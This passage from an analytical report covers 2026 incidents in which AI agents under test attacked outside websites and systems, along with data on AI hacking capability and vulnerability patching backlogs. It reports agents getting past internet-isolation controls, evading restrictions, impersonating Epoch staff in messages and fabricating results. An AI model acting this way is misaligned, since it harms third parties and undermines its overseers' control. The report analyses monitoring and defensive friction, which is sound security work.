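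Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), published on 13 November, describes how agents in a test run by Trajectory Labs targeted Epoch's site. When Epoch noticed, it set up a decoy address and a way for the agents to message its staff. Within three hours, the agents sent the decoy 36,411 requests and wrote 487 messages, some of them posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. Epoch consented to later tests, and the agents sent the real site more than 65,000 further requests. The report states that the agents accessed no private data.

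Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, running with the safeguards that Google builds into its developer service. Epoch did not verify this. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), Google launched the model on 13 October, a week before the first event, and Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November.

### Time to act and time to detect

The agents usually acted within hours or days, but it often took people months to find out.

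| Case in 2026 | When the agents acted | Who found out, and when | Days from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic, late July | Roughly 80 to 120 |
| German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | The public, about 4 September | 103 |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | The department, 25 September | 100 |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | The Australian government, 10 September | 84 |
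| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, 20 July | 9 |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 to 28 July | AISI, 28 July | 3 |
| Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch, the same day | 0 |

The last column is only a rough comparison because it measures different events. For example, Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Cable and colleagues date the start of that attack to 9 July, which would add two days. Google's case is missing because it is unclear when the company learned of it. Google disclosed it in September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

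Detection delays seem to have shrunk quickly during the year, partly because the table includes only incidents that people have already found. An incident on 20 October that took 100 days to detect would not come to light until late January 2027, so recent incidents look quicker to detect than they really are. Developers probably also watched their agents more closely after July.

Monitoring explains more of the difference. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, although its monitoring was not designed for that test. Epoch could monitor its own website. At the government data sites, the agents' activity looked much like ordinary, if excessive, use.

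Early warning signs did not always prevent incidents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Knight Capital's staff had similarly overlooked their 97 emails. OpenAI discovered its responsibility almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

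Investigating what agents did also takes far longer than the actions themselves. According to Arent's notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, the company reviewed over 7 billion records of agents' work, using more than 3 million hours of processor time. That would take 10,000 processors at least twelve and a half days of continuous running. Reporting can add more delay. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, a week after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

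The Australian government learned of the access so late that if it took three months to respond, as people did in the earlier worked example, its response would come nearly six months after the agent reached the files. In these cases, institutional friction slowed the people who had to respond much more than it slowed the agents.

### Which frictions were absent, which failed and which held

Holding back a model's release did not protect outsiders from agents that its developer was already running. The agents at OpenAI needed only a few racks of the company's own servers.

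Unreleased models may face less friction than released ones, because developers and testers often switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do. OpenAI (2026) argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a working protection but was not using it where its most capable model was running. However, this is OpenAI's own judgement after the event, and nobody can test it by rerunning the incident with the guardrails on.

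Barriers around the test environment failed repeatedly. OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and the agents in the Epoch case got around several restrictions, one after another. The AISI test had no such barrier because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's instruction that there was no internet access was wrong, so it probably made matters worse.

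Ordinary defences used by the people and organisations the agents reached worked better. The government sites in the United States and Canada withstood the attempts. The Medicare portal did not, but individual medical records were kept on other systems, which limited what the agent could reach. In AISI's case, a member of the public suspected that an agent's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

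The maintainer who rejected the malicious code is the best example of useful friction. The change could not affect anyone until the maintainer approved it, and the maintainer looked at it carefully. AISI acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. Firms are removing this friction. The software company that He and colleagues studied, for example, relaxed its human review when reviewers could not keep up. That company's reviewers were checking colleagues' work rather than a stranger's, but any maintainer who receives more code than they can read faces the same pressure to check less.

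### What the count leaves out

All of these cases are known because a company disclosed them, a victim noticed them or outsiders went looking. Journalists revealed Google's case, and independent researchers found the wiki and most of the attempts on government sites. The researchers had only the traces the agents left in public, so Cable and colleagues cannot rule out that other attempts succeeded. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

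It is also hard to tell how common incidents are without knowing how many runs had none. AISI published that number, and most of its runs went as intended. At OpenAI, roughly 700 agents out of tens of thousands joined the attack, which is at most a few per cent. But a low rate can produce many incidents when developers run so many agents. If one agent in 10,000 tried to enter an outside system each day, a company running 30,000 agents would have about three attempts a day.

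Later events are even harder to classify. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes another rise in cyber incidents in mid-November. Most of the organisations affected denied being attacked and said that AI had overloaded a system or that a hurried repair had crashed it. Mowshowitz says he doubts them but gives no evidence against their accounts. In October, Stewart wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's data appeared to show no increase in cyber incidents since the release of Fable 5. If both are right, either the rise came late or Epoch does not count the kind of disruption people noticed in November.

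### Contained accidents or a warning

The reassuring view is that these were contained accidents that ordinary security can prevent. Known harm was modest, and AISI found no real-world damage from its agents. Several cases came from tests that people had set up badly. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AISI's remedies are fairly conventional. It is restricting internet access, monitoring tests while they run and checking that agents can complete each task as intended.

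This view is probably right about most of the damage so far, but bad test design explains only some of the behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, agents took unauthorised actions even though they had the instructions needed to finish the task properly. The agents on the government data sites weren't taking hacking tests. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably because a genie grants a wish in ways the person never intended. OpenAI itself concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security.

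Others see the same events as a warning of something much worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On this view, the agents could reach outside systems immediately, and large-scale harm would have required only an intention to cause it and enough agents.

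The evidence that agents can reach outside systems immediately is strong, but reaching a system is easier than seriously damaging it. Many of the attempts failed against ordinary defences, and some consisted of a few basic probes. It is unknown whether an agent that set out to do harm would have got further. The attackers in the 2025 campaign intended harm, but they had a much weaker model and breached only a few of their roughly 30 targets. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more capable and far more numerous, but they were trying to pass a test. No disclosed case combines the newest models with people determined to use them for an attack.

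## Software vulnerabilities: faster discovery, slower repair

Software companies publish the security flaws they find in their products, and researchers count these reports every month. Government testers separately measure how well AI models can find and exploit flaws. Software security is therefore the best field for checking whether a capability jump shows up in statistics that AI developers don't compile. Researchers can also use it to study what happens after a discovery, because somebody has to repair each flaw.

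### How far hacking ability jumped

AISI's simulated 32-step attack ends with the attacker controlling a small company's whole network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. The first complete takeovers matter more to a network's owner than the six-step rise in the average.

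OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the simulation too, in 2 of its first 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second one that no model had solved before. A model can therefore become much more capable from one version to the next, without a new product release from which outsiders would learn of the change.

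AISI also estimates how long a hacking task can be, in expert working time, before models fail more than 20% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Only six tasks in the test take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so the test could no longer measure how capable the models were.

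Later models did better. In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32-step attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the hardened network that AISI described in December, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The five-hour success mentioned earlier was unusually quick. The medians were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

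Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that this doesn't prove AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models can break into some British company networks on their own.

### The rise in reported flaws

Organisations record publicly disclosed software flaws in a shared catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Each flaw normally gets a severity score from 0 to 10. Flaws that score 7 or more are rated high or critical, and are called "serious" here.

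Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux project, to avoid unreliable reports from other sources. It gives a total of about 1,500 for June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. An update puts June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500. Organisations revise their severity ratings, which raised the old record from about 440 to 490, so June's total is now a little over three times that record and July's is roughly five times.

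All reporting organisations published an average of about 1,630 serious flaws a month in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Serious flaws published | Change from the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2,926 | +54% |
| April | 2,561 | −12% |
| May | 3,247 | +27% |
| June | 4,125 | +27% |
| July | 5,422 | +31% |
| August | 7,045 | +30% |
| September | 7,749 | +10% |
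| October | 8,491 | +10% |

October's total was about five times the 2025 average, but the rise took half a year, partly because of disclosure rules. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. A flaw found on the day of the Mythos announcement could therefore stay private until early July.

The discoveries came much faster. Anthropic says that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement. All the organisations in the CVE data published only about 5,800 in April and May together. Friction smoothed the public statistics much more than the discoveries, so an observer who relied on the monthly count would have learned of the jump late and thought it more gradual than it was. Attackers who find flaws have no reason to follow the 90-day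 convention.

### Whether AI caused the rise

Epoch acknowledges that greater interest in finding flaws may have contributed to the rise in reported vulnerabilities, although it considers easier discovery almost certainly part of the cause. Changes in reporting practices can also raise the count without any jump in AI ability. Linux, for example, started assigning its own CVE entries in February 2024 and soon added thousands of them for bug fixes.

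The timing also points to more than one cause. In *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, Poleg counts flaws at twenty large suppliers and finds that the rise had begun by February. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview before it was announced, which may explain some of March's increase, but other models and ordinary security work probably contributed too.

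In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information and is a severe critic of the project. Its figure is a minimum for what Anthropic's models contributed, because outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own software with Mythos and quietly fixed, as Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026).

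The share of entries rated serious rose from 41% in 2025 to 53% between May and October 2026, calculated from Epoch's table, so trivial reports are a poor explanation for the increase in entries. This evidence is imperfect because organisations usually rate their own flaws. AI therefore probably caused much of the increase, though the data can't show how much came from one model.

### From a finding to a fix

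A discovered flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms it, someone writes a fix and users install it. Anthropic's figures for open-source software show how slowly the first two steps go. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves the May counts of reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts.

| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May | 2 November |
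|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws. That estimate is probably too long, because some reports are mistaken or unimportant and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

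Much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% of those, but only 1,862 checked findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says limited capacity has delayed many others. Human checking limits the pace here, as it did for code at the company He and colleagues studied.

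Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without outside checks, in some cases at the maintainers' request. This gets the information to them sooner but leaves them to do the checking. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Even if all nine prove real, fewer than half of the reports will be valid. One project is a small sample, but this result is a reason not to apply the 94% rate to unchecked findings.

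Many maintainers have little time for this work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a review of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, which many applications use to read data files. He stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income. In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design fixes.

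VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes from the project, 15 of them added since early September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen checked this criticism against Anthropic's data and found that part of it rests on a misreading. The 217 comes from a public ledger of individual findings, which Anthropic updates in batches. Anthropic's overall count is 629 fixes, which is still only an eighth of the flaws reported.

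Bruce Schneier was also suspicious of the small number of repairs. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected to Anthropic withholding details and expecting people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep details secret before a fix exists, since they would help attackers, but the secrecy also makes its totals hard to check.

### Installing the fix before an attack

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch. That average covers only completed repairs, and the project was only weeks old, so flaws that take months to fix were not yet counted. The true average is therefore probably longer. The two-week figure also leaves out the time users take to install a fix after the maintainer releases it, and they remain unprotected until they do.

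The NCSC now tells organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours, not days. This will be hardest for those with old or specialised equipment. As early as April, Fortune (2026) quoted Shane Fry of RunSafe Security as saying that discovery was outpacing patching, especially in industrial systems. A factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and its supplier may no longer make updates for it.

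A surge in fixes also gives everyone more to install. Suppose one in 50 of the serious flaws published each month affects software that a hospital uses. Its staff would have had about 34 to deal with in October 2025 and about 170 in October 2026. Unless the hospital automates this work or adds staff, each fix waits longer to be installed, even though suppliers are producing fixes faster.

Evidence about how soon attackers exploit flaws is thinner. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), a secondary source, reports a finding by the security firm Mandiant that the average exploit now arrives a week before the patch. It also describes one case where attackers began scanning for a flaw less than four hours after its disclosure. Mandiant's average can include only exploited flaws, so it doesn't mean that attackers beat defenders to most flaws. The roundup dates from May, too early for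 Mandiant's figure to provide much evidence about the effect of Mythos.

VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws whose discovery it credits to Anthropic. This is reassuring, because it shows that many discoveries need not lead to as many attacks. But other attacks may have gone unnoticed, since attackers may hide their work and organisations sometimes take months to notice an intrusion. The 442 also exclude thousands of findings that are not yet public, which may be more dangerous because most have no fix.

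### How slow repair widens the period of exposure

An AI model can look for flaws as soon as it has the software and enough computing power. Repair depends on maintainers, testing, approval and the people who run each affected machine. A better model can therefore speed up discovery much more than repair.

In a simple model, the number of days a user is exposed to attack is

E = R − (H + A)

where R is the time from a defender's discovery to an installed fix, H is the defenders' head start with the new model, and A is the time attackers then need to find and exploit the same flaw. If the result is negative, the user has the fix before the attackers are ready, and exposure is zero.

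Suppose a vulnerability takes defenders 60 days to repair and attackers 50 days to exploit, and both start at the same time. The user is exposed for 10 days. If a new model cuts the repair time to 30 days and the attackers' time to 5, the exposure grows to 25 days even though repair is twice as fast. A 25-day head start for defenders would remove the exposure.

Attackers face friction as well. AISI notes that they would have to get past developers' safeguards and monitoring, gain access to a network and avoid its security team. Each obstacle increases A and helps defenders. But an attacker with an open-weight model avoids the developer's safeguards, and a small firm may have no security team.

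### Whether first access gave defenders enough time

Supporters of restricted release can reply that defenders used Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable, and that AI can help write fixes as well as find flaws. The figures best support this argument when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

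Firms also used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, thirty times the rate at which open-source projects fixed the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to them. The gap is not a fair measure of relative speed, because the total combines the work of many firms and Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the gap to firms repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

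The rise in CVE entries is partly good news because large suppliers often publish a flaw together with its fix. Suppliers had probably already fixed many of the 2,500 serious flaws in Epoch's July count, but their customers still had to install the updates.

Money can speed up repair elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat backed the Lightwell project with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. Since June, the companies have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software. That is about 100 a month, close to the rate at which maintainers fixed the flaws Anthropic reported. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the companies did not name the affected software or give severity ratings, so outsiders cannot judge how important the repairs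 were.

Lightwell also adapts fixes to the old software versions that firms still run, so they don't need a complete upgrade. Its customers get these fixes through their existing systems, while everyone else must wait for the public release. As with early access to Mythos, the organisations with the most resources benefit first.

For open-source software outside such programmes, the head start looks much too short. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, but clearing Anthropic's November backlog would take nearly four years at the average pace of repair since May. Even at five times that pace, it would take about nine months. Maintainers can protect more people by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, but only if the reports identify those flaws correctly.

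Other people are already finding some of the same flaws as Anthropic. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic has marked about 1,650 of its findings as duplicates, and argues that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaws first. Some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but other people found the rest, so an attacker could also discover a flaw that Anthropic has kept private.

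Anthropic expects this danger to be temporary, because developers will eventually use similar models to catch flaws before releasing software. That would stop many new flaws from reaching users but would not fix equipment already in use. A hospital scanner or factory controller that can't receive updates will remain vulnerable until somebody replaces it or disconnects it from the network.
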